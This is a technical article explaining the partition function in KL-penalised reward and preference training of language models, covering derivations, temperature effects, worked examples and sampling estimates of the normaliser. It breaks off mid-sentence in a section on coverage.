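# The partition function in reward-based and preference-based training of language models

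## Where the normalising sum comes from

The partition function, or normaliser, is a sum over every response a language model could give to a prompt. Each term is the response's probability under a fixed starting model, multiplied by an exponential of its reward. The sum arises because developers usually train a model to earn reward while penalising it for drifting away from the starting model. The exact solution to this problem multiplies each response's starting probability by that exponential, then divides by the sum so that the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute the sum for a real language model, and many of the differences among training methods come from how they handle this problem.

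### Policy, reward and penalty

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The model therefore defines a distribution π(y|x) over whole responses y to a prompt x (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy.

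The reward r(x,y) is a single number for the finished response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two texts a person would prefer. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a checker, which compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. The two objectives differ only in the source of r, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states.

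If training only maximised expected reward, the best policy would put all of its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on the few that tie for first place. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and it is the standard reason for not maximising reward alone. It would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In practice the text becomes less fluent and less varied, and they list reports of this from translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that a learned reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, so high scores on very different text are unreliable.

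The remedy is a penalty. Trainers fix a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before this stage of training, and for each prompt they maximise

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π || π_ref),

where the average runs over responses from π. The KL divergence is the expected value, again over responses from π, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), a difference known as the log-ratio. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The temperature β sets the price of separation. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and β = 0.5 for summarisation. Other papers write τ for the same quantity, and some use β for its inverse, which is a reliable source of confusion when comparing formulas.

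### Solving for the best policy

The solution takes three lines of algebra. First, put the reward and the penalty under one average and take out a factor of −β:

J(π) = −β E[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x,y)/β ].

The last two terms combine into the logarithm of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), so the bracket compares π with the reference policy after each response's probability has grown or shrunk according to its reward. That second object is almost a probability distribution. All of its entries are non-negative, but they do not add up to one. They add up to

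Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β),

and this is the normaliser. Dividing by it gives a proper distribution, the target policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Now replace π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) in the bracket by Z(x) π*(y|x). Since Z(x) is the same for every response, its logarithm comes out of the average, and what remains inside is a KL divergence:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π || π*).

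Only the second term depends on π. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is π*, and the maximum of the objective is V*(x) = β log Z(x), the soft value of the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues give this derivation in an appendix. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, write V*(x) in the same form and interpret log Z(x) as the upper limit on performance under the penalty.

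A second derivation gives the same result using Lagrange multipliers. *Learning When to Think* (2026) differentiates the objective with respect to each response's probability, subject to the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. The derivative determines each probability up to a common constant, and the constraint makes that constant 1/Z(x). This derivation makes it clear that the sum appears because π has to be a probability distribution, not because of anything specific to rewards.

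Differentiation only finds a stationary point, so the second route also needs an argument for cases where some probabilities are zero. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers these cases. A policy that gives any probability to a response the reference policy can never produce has an infinite KL divergence, so such responses drop out of the problem and contribute nothing to Z(x). The optimum gives every other response a positive probability, because moving a tiny amount of probability onto a response that had none always lowers the penalty by more than it can lower the reward.

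The derivation optimises over all distributions, but Korbak and colleagues note that a network with finitely many parameters may not be able to represent π*. The identity still holds within any family of policies, so the policy with the highest J in that family also has the smallest KL(π || π*).

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes the optimum in terms of the advantage, as π* = π_ref exp(advantage/β), without explicitly dividing by Z(x). For whole responses, the advantage is r(x,y) − V*(x), and V*(x) is β log Z(x), so using the formula still requires the sum.

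### Why nobody adds it up

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 different responses of exactly 100 tokens, and responses to reasoning problems often run to thousands of tokens. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* that the last layer of a language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so in principle every sequence contributes to the sum. Computing each term would take one pass through the reference model and one call to the reward function.

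Language models already normalise their probabilities, but only over the next token, where the sum has one term for each vocabulary entry. The factor exp(r(x,y)/β) depends on the finished response. Calculating how far the target policy raises the probability of a particular first token would therefore require averaging that factor over every possible continuation, which is the same problem starting one token later.

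What rescues the situation is that each term carries the weight π_ref(y|x). A sum weighted by probabilities is an average:

Z(x) = E[exp(r(x,y)/β)], with y drawn from π_ref.

The obvious way to estimate Z(x) is to sample responses from the reference model, score them, divide each reward by β, exponentiate and take the mean. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) observe that Z(x) depends only on how often the reference policy earns each reward, not on the text of the responses. It is the moment generating function of the reward distribution, evaluated at 1/β. A practical number of samples may not give a usable estimate, however. Matrenok and colleagues attribute the difficulty to rare, high rewards, because exponentiation magnifies them most.

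Korbak and colleagues interpret this average by reading the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, where π_ref is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence for each response, and Z(x) is the overall probability of the evidence. If β = 1 and the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, Z(x) is the chance that a random sample from the reference model is inoffensive. When a reward is above zero, exp(r/β) exceeds one and can't be a probability, but the formula for π* still holds. Adding a constant c to every reward for a prompt multiplies Z(x) by exp(c/β) and leaves π* unchanged.

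### A worked example

Take a question with a checkable answer. The reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for anything else, and the reference model is correct 10% of the time. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) expands the partition function by distinct reward values, and here there are only two, so the sum over all possible texts shrinks to

Z = 0.9 × exp(0) + 0.1 × exp(1/β) = 0.9 + 0.1 exp(1/β).

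| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on a correct response, exp(1/β) | 7.39 | 22,026 |
| Normaliser Z | 1.64 | 2,204 |
| Log-normaliser log Z | 0.494 | 7.698 |
| Soft value V* = β log Z | 0.247 | 0.770 |
| Chance that the target policy is correct | 45% | 99.96% |
| Penalty the target policy pays | 0.204 | 0.230 |

In the last three rows, at β = 0.5, the target policy's expected reward of 0.451 minus its penalty of 0.204 gives a score of 0.247. The reference model has no penalty and scores 0.1.

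At β = 0.5, the best policy is still wrong more often than right because further increases in accuracy would add more penalty than reward. A policy that keeps only the reference model's correct responses has a KL divergence from the reference of log 10, about 2.30. Its penalty is therefore 1.15 and its score is −0.15, which is worse than the unchanged reference model's score. At β = 0.1, the same policy has a penalty of only 0.230 and scores 0.7697, just below the optimum of 0.7698.

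The target policy multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z, which is 4.5 at β = 0.5 and almost exactly 10 at β = 0.1. If the reference model produces one correct solution three times as often as another, the target policy does too. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* explains this by splitting the KL divergence into two parts. One measures the change in how often each class of response occurs, and the other measures changes within each class. When the reward depends only on the class, changes within a class increase the penalty without increasing the reward, so the optimal policy makes none.

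This calculation took one line because the 10% was given. For a real prompt, nobody knows the figure in advance. It varies from prompt to prompt, and log Z changes with it.

### Following the gradient or fitting the target

The identity J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π || π*) gives two ways to describe the same problem, and each is the basis for a family of training methods. Matrenok and colleagues call these families policy improvement and policy fitting.

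Policy improvement methods follow the gradient of J. The trainer samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and adjusts the parameters to make the better ones more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic example, uses a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic and instead compares each response with others to the same prompt. Neither method computes Z(x), because β log Z(x) does not depend on the policy's parameters and so has no gradient. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes, PPO and GRPO optimise surrogate objectives that approximate J, so π* describes the solution to the idealised problem rather than the policy that a particular run produces.

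Methods of this kind work best on-policy, meaning on responses from the policy they are updating. Large training systems don't follow this strictly because it is inefficient. Some responses take far longer to generate than others, so engineers generate in big batches or run generation in parallel with training, and the policy has changed by the time a response is scored. Xu and colleagues call the resulting instability a "staleness tax". The usual fix, clipped importance weights, helps only partly and makes the algorithm harder to analyse.

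Policy fitting starts from the formula for π* instead. Taking logarithms gives

log π*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = r(x,y)/β − log Z(x).

This holds for each response separately, whoever or whatever wrote it. A trainer can therefore put the trainable policy π in place of π* and measure how badly the equation fails:

residual = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x,y)/β + log Z(x).

The residual is zero for every response exactly when the policy equals the target. In the worked example at β = 0.5, training begins with π = π_ref, so the log-ratio is zero. The residual is then −1.51 for correct responses, which are still less likely than under the target, and +0.49 for wrong ones, which are more likely. The average residual over the policy's own responses equals KL(π || π*), here 0.29. Multiplying this by β gives 0.147, the gap between the starting score of 0.1 and the best possible score of 0.247.

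The natural loss is the squared residual. Matrenok and colleagues write it with the whole expression multiplied by β, and describe it as the most direct regression that the closed form allows. Xu and colleagues study the same loss with a reference that changes each round, when the previous policy becomes π_ref and the trainer fits a new target. In both versions, the responses can come from an old dataset, a stale copy of the policy or another model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, also belongs to this family, although it compares two responses at a time and classifies them instead of regressing.

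That freedom requires including the term log Z(x) in the loss, and the trainer has to supply its value. Xu and colleagues show that if the value is exact and the network can represent the target, minimising the loss recovers the optimal update. In practice the trainer has to estimate it from the same few responses used for training, and they warn that the estimate can be highly unstable at small temperatures.

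Korbak and colleagues would say that fitting a target is the right description of both families. They argue that maximising reward without a divergence term makes language models degenerate, while methods other than reinforcement learning that minimise a divergence to a target do about as well as KL-penalised reinforcement learning. This is a fair case for taking π* seriously as an object, but it leaves open which family trains better. They also concede that the Bayesian view gives limited guidance on practical choices such as hyperparameters.

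### Older relatives

The formula for π* is much older than language models. In statistical physics, the Boltzmann distribution gives a system at a fixed temperature a probability of being in each state proportional to the exponential of minus its energy over the temperature, and the partition function is the sum that normalises it. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) applies this to language models, with reward as negative energy and the reference model as the base measure, which weights each state before energy is taken into account. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) brought the same structure to control theory. A controller incurs a KL penalty for changing how a random process moves between states, and the optimal transition probabilities are the uncontrolled ones multiplied by an exponentiated value and divided by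 a normaliser. Exponentiating the value function makes the equation for it linear. If partial responses are the states and the reference model is the uncontrolled process, Todorov's exponentiated value at the prompt is Z(x). The linearity is of little help with text, since the equation has one unknown for every partial response. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues addressed the inverse problem of recovering a reward from demonstrated behaviour, using a single normaliser over whole sequences of decisions. For sequence models, Korbak and colleagues trace the KL-penalised objective to work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues in 2017.

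Policy-fitting methods handle log Z(x) in several ways. DPO and related methods compare responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. Matrenok and colleagues transform the reward so that its distribution under the reference policy is known, which gives Z a closed form. Other methods sample from the reference model once, before training, and store an estimate for each prompt. The Kimi K1.5 and K2 models were trained with a cruder approximation that replaces β log Z(x) with the average reward of the sampled responses. Another option is to train a network to predict the term. A method can also avoid regression and imitate responses in proportion to their exponentiated reward, in which case the normaliser reappears as the sum of the weights.

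## What the temperature does to the sum

For a given prompt, reward and reference policy, the normaliser Z(x) depends only on the temperature β. As β falls from very large to very small, the soft value V*(x) = β log Z(x) rises from the reference policy's average reward to the highest reward of any response that policy can produce. Most of the practical problems with Z(x) come from training at small β.

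### From the mean to the maximum

When β is large, r/β is small, and the exponential expands as 1 + r/β + r²/(2β²) + …. Averaging over responses from the reference policy gives

Z(x) = 1 + E[r]/β + E[r²]/(2β²) + …

Now take the logarithm, using log(1 + u) = u − u²/2 + …. The square of the mean subtracts from E[r²] and leaves the variance. Multiplying by β then gives

V*(x) = E[r] + Var[r]/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) + …,

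where κ₃ is the third central moment, a measure of skew. At very large β only the mean survives, which is the justification for methods that replace β log Z(x) with an average reward.

In the running example the mean is 0.1, the variance is 0.09 and κ₃ is 0.072. At β = 1 the three terms add up to 0.157, and the true value is 0.159. At β = 0.1 they add up to 1.75, but the true value cannot exceed 1. Adding more terms doesn't help, because the series for this prompt converges only when β is above about 0.26.

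For small β, factor out the largest exponential instead. Let r_max be the highest reward the reference policy can earn and q the probability that it does so. Splitting the sum by reward value, as in the worked example, gives, to leading order,

V*(x) = r_max − β log(1/q),

and the error shrinks like β exp(−Δ/β), where Δ is the gap between the best reward and the second best. The formula is also the score of a policy that keeps only the reference model's top-scoring responses.

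### Two derivatives

Differentiating log Z(x) with respect to 1/β brings down a factor of r in each term, and dividing by Z(x) turns the weights into the target policy:

∂ log Z(x) / ∂(1/β) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) r(x,y) / Z(x) = E[r(x,y)], with y drawn from π*.

Differentiating again gives the variance of the reward under π*. Variance is never negative, so the expected reward under π* never falls as β decreases.

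For the soft value, the product rule gives

∂V*(x)/∂β = log Z(x) − E[r(x,y)]/β, again with y drawn from π*.

The log-ratio of the target π* to π_ref is r/β − log Z(x), and its average under π* is KL(π* || π_ref). The derivative of β log Z(x) with respect to β is therefore −KL(π* || π_ref). A small increase in β raises the penalty on the target's existing divergence from π_ref. The target also shifts, but the shift has no first-order effect on β log Z(x) because π* was already the best policy at the old β.

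| β | log Z | V* | Target's accuracy | Target's KL from π_ref | Mean + variance/(2β) | 1 − β log 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0105 | 0.105 | 10.9% | 0.0005 | 0.105 | −22.0 |
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 23.2% | 0.073 | 0.145 | −1.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.494 | 0.247 | 45.1% | 0.408 | 0.190 | −0.151 |
| 0.2 | 2.756 | 0.551 | 94.3% | 1.958 | 0.325 | 0.539 |
| 0.1 | 7.698 | 0.770 | 99.96% | 2.298 | 0.550 | 0.770 |

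The last two columns are the large-β and small-β approximations to V*. When β falls from 0.2 to 0.1, V* rises by 0.219. This is a slope of 2.19, which lies between the two KL values, as it should.

The first derivative can also be used to measure the temperature a trained policy has actually reached. For two target policies at different temperatures, the difference in 1/β times the difference in expected reward equals the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* applies this to Qwen3.5-9B, trained for eight rounds to choose the next step in two small tasks, with the reference refreshed after each round and β = 0.375 throughout. If every round reached its optimum, the values of 1/β would add up, and the final policy would match a single optimisation at β = 0.375/8, or about 0.047. The measured policies behaved as if β were 3.04 times that value on the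 first task (roughly 0.14) and 3.45 times on the second (roughly 0.16). In runs on the first task with β of 1.5 or more per round, the gap nearly vanished. The paper's explanation is that training at low β stops too early, with too few updates and samples to reach the target.

### What a low temperature buys and costs

The accuracy column also gives the share of Z that comes from correct responses, which contribute 0.1 exp(1/β) to the sum. These responses are a tenth of the reference model's output, and they supply 23% of Z at β = 1 and 99.96% at β = 0.1. If the reference model were right only once in a thousand attempts, correct responses would still supply 96% of Z at β = 0.1, and a small sample would usually miss them all. A lower temperature lets the policy earn more reward, but it also makes Z depend more on responses that the reference model rarely writes.

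With a reward of 0 or 1, the target's log-odds of being correct are the reference model's log-odds plus 1/β. Dymetman (2026) suggests in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* choosing a target accuracy and working back to β, since accuracy is easier to interpret. For the running example, a target accuracy of 50% requires β = 0.455. A prompt that the reference model solves once in a thousand attempts needs β = 0.145 to reach the same accuracy, and at that setting the running example's target is 99.1% accurate. Using a single β across a dataset therefore requires very different amounts of change from one prompt to the next.

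A second problem remains even when Z is exact. As β approaches zero, the target approaches the reference model restricted to its correct responses. A real network may be unable to represent that distribution, and Dymetman argues that a low β then favours policies that concentrate on a few correct answers. His toy case has five responses, three of them correct. One candidate policy is 93% correct and almost preserves the reference model's proportions, while another is 98% correct but puts 88% of its probability on a single response. His figures imply that the second scores higher when β is below about 0.064. The candidates are hand-picked, but this threshold falls within the usual range of β, which Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put at 0.01 to 0.1.

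### Other temperatures and other symbols

The τ in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) is the same quantity as β, so its values need no conversion. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) and *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) multiply the reward by β, so their values have to be inverted. FlowRL's setting of 15 becomes 0.067. GFlowRL's default of 8, chosen from a sweep in which results varied little between 1 and 10, becomes 0.125.

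DPO causes a subtler confusion. It predicts which of two responses people prefer by multiplying the gap between their log-ratios by β and applying a logistic function. As Lee, Han and colleagues note in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), β is an inverse temperature for this classifier, although it is a temperature for the target policy. *SP^2DPO* (2026) accordingly describes a larger β as producing stronger updates and a smaller one as keeping the policy closer to the reference. This is right for the first steps, when the log-ratios are zero and the gradient is proportional to β, but at the optimum a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. If 80% of people prefer one response, the gap between the log-ratios settles at (log 4)/β, which is 13.9 at β = 0.1 and 2.8 at β = 0.5.

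The sampling temperature, often also written τ, is a different quantity. It applies when the model generates text, raising each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and renormalising at every step, without using any reward. This generally gives a different distribution from raising the probabilities of whole responses to the power 1/τ and normalising once. Suppose a model starts with A 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely endings, and with B 40% of the time, always followed by the same ending. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, the model starts with A 69% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses and normalising once would make it start with B 82% of the time, because B's single response has a probability of 40%, while each of A's has a probability of 6%.

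*Potential emergence in LLM agents* reports that lowering the sampling temperature of trained models from 1 to 0.7 concentrated their choices and raised their mean reward. It did not strengthen the pattern that training had produced, in which one score per state predicts the odds of moving between states. Sampling temperature also matters when estimating Z(x), because averaging exp(r/β) over reference responses sampled at 0.7 estimates the normaliser for a different reference distribution.

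### Dividing by length

A log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so it tends to grow with the response. Zhu and colleagues report that fitting the squared residual on reasoning responses of up to 8,000 tokens leads to exploding gradients. FlowRL therefore divides the log-ratio by the response length |y|, leaving the reward and the normaliser as they were. The residual becomes

(1/|y|) [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] − r(x,y)/β + log C(x),

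where C(x) is the constant that FlowRL calls Z(x). Setting the residual to zero and solving for the policy gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(|y| r(x,y)/β) / C(x)^|y|.

Liu and colleagues, whose GFlowRL uses the same division, derive this in an appendix. The reward is multiplied by the length. If every response has L tokens, the result is the ordinary target at temperature β/L, with C(x)^L as its normaliser. For responses of 1,000 tokens, FlowRL's temperature of 0.067 becomes 0.000067, so the stated penalty would barely affect the final policy if training reached the loss's minimum.

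When responses differ in length, the divisor C(x)^|y| differs between them, so it is no longer a normaliser. C(x) must still make the probabilities sum to one, and the value that does so is neither Σ π_ref exp(r/β) nor the same sum with rewards multiplied by length.

Suppose that in the running example, at β = 0.5, half of the correct responses have 100 tokens and half have 200. Wrong answers of similar length have practically no probability. If u = exp(100(2 − log C)), the probabilities sum to one when 0.05u + 0.05u² = 1, so u = 4. The short correct responses get 20% of the probability and the long ones 80%, although both groups have the same reward and the same probability under the reference model. Log C is 1.986, compared with 0.494 for the true log-normaliser.

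Liu and colleagues accept this distortion in exchange for stable optimisation. They call it mild because response lengths vary only modestly within a rollout group on reasoning benchmarks. By the same calculation, the split is about 55 to 45 if the long responses are only 10% longer, so their description holds when lengths vary this little.

Length normalisation is also common in DPO, for a different reason. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, explains that a difference in length alone can create a gap between two responses when log-ratios are summed, so it uses the mean log-ratio per token, with β = 5. Although this is fifty times the usual 0.1, it is equivalent to 0.05 on the summed scale for responses of 100 tokens. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the conversion explicit by multiplying an ordinary β of 0.05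 by the median response length in the training data.

The evidence that this change helps is mixed. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) reports that it led to shorter responses and steadier training. *SimPO* (2024) found that adding it to DPO gave no consistent gain, and that it helped significantly only in a setting where the preference data had a strong length bias.

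### Varying the temperature during training

Since a single β suits some prompts better than others, several methods adjust it during training. *β-DPO* (2024) raises β for batches in which the policy already separates the preferred response from the rejected one by more than a running average, and lowers it for the others. It adjusts β by batch because a separate β for each pair could make training unstable.

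Lee and colleagues adjust β for each preference pair. For whole responses, the target at temperature β/λ is proportional to (π*)^λ π_ref^(1−λ), where π* is the target at β. Computing this exactly requires a new normaliser, so they approximate it by applying the mixture token by token. This estimates how the policy would treat a pair if it had been trained at a slightly different β. The method lowers or raises β for a pair if that change would widen the preferred response's lead.

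On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, was 40.3% for DPO, 43.4% for β-DPO and 46.4% for the per-pair method. The DPO and β-DPO figures come from earlier papers, not from reruns under matched conditions. On MT-Bench, another chatbot benchmark, DPO and the per-pair method both scored 8.0. β-DPO raises β where the policy is confident, while the per-pair method tends to raise it where the policy is confused. The papers on both methods report gains over a fixed β, so it is hard to accept either explanation for the gains.

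Changing β changes Z(x). This doesn't affect DPO, because both responses in a pair share the same β and so Z(x) cancels. A regression method would have to recompute log Z(x) for each β, which is easy if the trainer has stored the sampled rewards but impossible from the old log Z(x) alone. A*-PO, which estimates the normaliser before training, deliberately uses one temperature for the estimate and another for the policy update.

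### Splitting the temperature in two

The KL penalty does two jobs. It equals the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log π_ref over the policy's responses, minus the policy's own entropy, the average of −log π. The first keeps the policy on text that the reference model finds likely, and the second keeps it varied. Slocum and colleagues give the jobs separate weights. With β on the cross-entropy and η on the entropy, the optimum is

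π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)^(β/η) exp(r(x,y)/η) / Z(x).

*Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the same form and notes that setting η above β gives unlikely responses an extra boost. If the reference model writes one correct solution three times as often as another, η = 2β reduces that ratio to 1.7. The new Z(x) is harder to handle because it depends on each response's reference probability as well as its reward, so the reference model's rate of correct responses is no longer enough to determine it.

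Slocum and colleagues want more entropy than the standard target allows. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, the standard target at β = 0.1 assigns the preferred answer a probability of 99.9999%. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and compared 100 short stories from each setting. Using η = 2β increased variety about as much as sampling the DPO model at a temperature of 1.4, and produced far fewer garbled words.

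*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (Omura, Fujita and Kataoka, 2025) mostly lowers the entropy instead. On another Mistral-based model, lowering η to 0.9β raised the score from 26.4 to 28.8 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 59.6 to 60.9 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The GSM8K gain is about the size of the variation across the three training runs. At a sampling temperature of 1, the entropy of the outputs fell from 1.32 to 1.11. More entropy helped on HumanEval, a programming test, where the model solved more problems with η = 1.1β than with standard DPO when it had over 100 attempts at each.

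## Estimating the sum from samples

The plain estimate of Z(x) uses N responses from the reference policy, y₁ to y_N:

Ẑ = (1/N) Σ_i exp(r(x,y_i)/β).

The weight of a response is exp(r/β). Every weight has expected value Z(x), so Ẑ is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages to Z(x), for any N and any temperature. At low temperatures, however, most of that average comes from a few batches with very large values of Ẑ. Training losses also contain log Z(x), which log Ẑ underestimates on average.

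### The bias of the logarithm

The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality E[log Ẑ] is at most log Z. To see how far below it falls, expand log Ẑ around Z:

log Ẑ = log Z + (Ẑ − Z)/Z − (Ẑ − Z)²/(2Z²) + …

The second term averages to zero. The third averages to the variance of Ẑ divided by 2Z², and the variance of Ẑ is the variance of a single weight divided by N. To leading order, then,

E[log Ẑ] ≈ log Z − Var(exp(r/β)) / (2NZ²).

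In the running example at β = 0.1, a correct response has weight 22,026, a wrong one has weight 1, and log Z is 7.70. The relative variance, Var(exp(r/β))/Z², is 8.99. The number of correct responses in a batch follows a binomial distribution, so the exact bias is easy to compute and compare with the approximation.

| Samples N | Chance of no correct response | Mean of log Ẑ | True bias | Leading term |
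|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.00 | 6.70 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 65.6% | 3.00 | 4.70 | 1.12 |
| 16 | 18.5% | 6.33 | 1.36 | 0.28 |
| 64 | 0.1% | 7.61 | 0.088 | 0.070 |

With 16 samples, the leading term is about a fifth of the true bias because some batches contain no correct response. All the weights in such a batch are 1, so log Ẑ is 0 instead of 7.70. These batches add 0.185 × 7.70 = 1.43 to the bias. In the remaining batches, log Ẑ averages slightly more than log Z, which reduces the bias by 0.06. The expansion assumes that Ẑ is close to Z, but in a batch without a correct response Ẑ is 1 and Z is 2,204. The terms written out above would put the shortfall of such a batch at 1.5 instead of 7.70.

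The approximation also misses the growth in bias as β falls. The relative variance levels off at 9, so the leading term levels off at 0.28 for N = 16, but the shortfall of an empty batch keeps growing like 1/β. At β = 0.05 the true bias is 3.2. At β = 0.5 the shortfall is only 0.49, and the approximation is accurate, giving 0.043 when the true bias is 0.042.

Variance contributes more to the error than bias does. At β = 0.1 and N = 16, log Ẑ has a standard deviation of 3.05 from batch to batch, because it is 0 in some batches and nearly always between 7.2 and 8.9 in the rest. The usual approximation, √(relative variance / N), gives a standard deviation of 0.75.

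The training method in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stored Ẑ for each prompt, and the paper derives a bound on the bias that holds at every N. The derivation stops the expansion at the squared term and replaces Z in that term's denominator with an unknown value ξ between Ẑ and Z, which makes the formula exact. If no weight is below a, then ξ is at least a, and the bias is at most Var(exp(r/β))/(2Na²). The bias therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, but the bound is of little numerical use at low temperatures. With a = 1, it is about 1.4 million for the running example at N = 16.

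### Rewards with a long tail

The sum is fairly easy to estimate when the reward is 0 or 1, because the relative variance cannot exceed the odds against a correct response. Reward models produce a continuous score, for which the relative variance can be far larger.

Suppose the rewards of reference responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The mean multiplies every weight by the same factor, so set it to zero. The average of exp(r/β) is then exp(σ²/(2β²)). Squaring a weight doubles its exponent, so the average squared weight is exp(2σ²/β²). Dividing this by the square of the first average and subtracting one gives

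relative variance = exp(σ²/β²) − 1.

The relative variance depends only on the ratio σ/β. At σ/β = 2 it is 54, and about 5,400 samples are needed to reduce the standard error of Ẑ to 10% of Z. At σ/β = 3 the same accuracy takes 810,000 samples.

For σ = 1 and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues conclude that a reasonable signal-to-noise ratio needs about 10^40 samples per prompt. In their appendix, they set N = e^100, which is closer to 3 × 10^43. At that N, the ratio of the mean of Ẑ to its standard deviation is 1, so the typical error is as large as Z. A ratio of 10 would need 100 times as many samples.

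They also claim, too strongly, that any reward distribution with an infinite right tail behaves at least as badly as the normal distribution. A tail that falls faster than the normal distribution's gives a smaller variance at low β, although the variance still grows exponentially. For rewards with only a few possible values, they recommend estimating how often each value occurs and computing Z from those frequencies. This gives the same number as Ẑ, so it doesn't help when a batch contains no correct response.

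The variance also overstates the number of samples needed. In this example, rewards under the target policy are normally distributed around σ²/β = 10, ten standard deviations above the reference mean, and responses with rewards near that level contribute most of Z. The average squared weight comes mostly from responses with rewards twenty standard deviations above the reference mean, and an estimate of Z can be accurate without including any of them.

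Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that an accurate estimate takes about exp(KL(π* || π_ref)) samples. With substantially fewer, Ẑ is probably well below Z, and with substantially more, it is probably close. The margin needed on either side depends on how much the logarithm of π*/π_ref varies under the target. For the normal rewards, the KL divergence is σ²/(2β²) = 50, so the threshold is around e^50, or 5 × 10^21, and the exponent is uncertain by something on the order of 10. This is far fewer samples than e^100, but still impossible to draw. For the running example, the threshold is about 10, which is the average number of attempts the reference model needs to produce one correct response.

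The KL count is never larger than the variance count, since exp(KL) is at most one plus the relative variance. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the gap has no upper limit, and works through a case in which the mean squared error is infinite but the KL divergence is finite. This happens because the KL divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which reduces the influence of rare, very large ones.

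When rewards are standard normal and the true log Z is 50, a practical sample of 16 gives a log Ẑ near 15, because the largest of the 16 rewards averages about 1.8 and its weight dominates the sum. A million samples raise the estimate to about 35.

### Checking whether an estimate has converged

A trainer cannot use any of these thresholds to decide when to stop sampling, because they depend on the target policy. The natural substitute is to estimate the variance from the sampled weights, but Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this test is unreliable. For any tolerance, there is a single sample size by which the test will very probably indicate success on any problem, however hard. The running example shows the same fault. When all 16 responses are wrong, the weights are identical, so the estimate of 0 has a standard error of 0.

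They propose instead checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over many batches. For the running example with 16 samples, that share is 0.54, far above their suggested cut-off of 0.01. In a single empty batch the share is 1/16, the lowest value it can take, so averaging over many batches is essential, but this multiplies the number of samples needed for every prompt.

They show that even the repeated test can fail when half of the target's probability is on one point that samples rarely hit. The equivalent here is a prompt the reference model solves once in a million attempts. At β = 0.05, its log Z is 6.19. With 200 samples per batch, the prompt passes the test with a share of 0.005, even though nearly every batch gives an estimate of 0 for log Z.

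### Coverage

Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, give a more general answer to how many samples Z requires. They start from the density ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which equals exp(r/β)/Z(x), a response's weight divided by the average weight. The coverage at a threshold M is the probability that a response from the target policy has a density ratio of at least M:

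Cov_M = Pr[ π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≥ M ], with y drawn from π*.

Despite the name, a high value at a large M is bad news, since it means that much of the target consists of responses the reference policy rarely writes. The integrated coverage is the area under this curve up to M:

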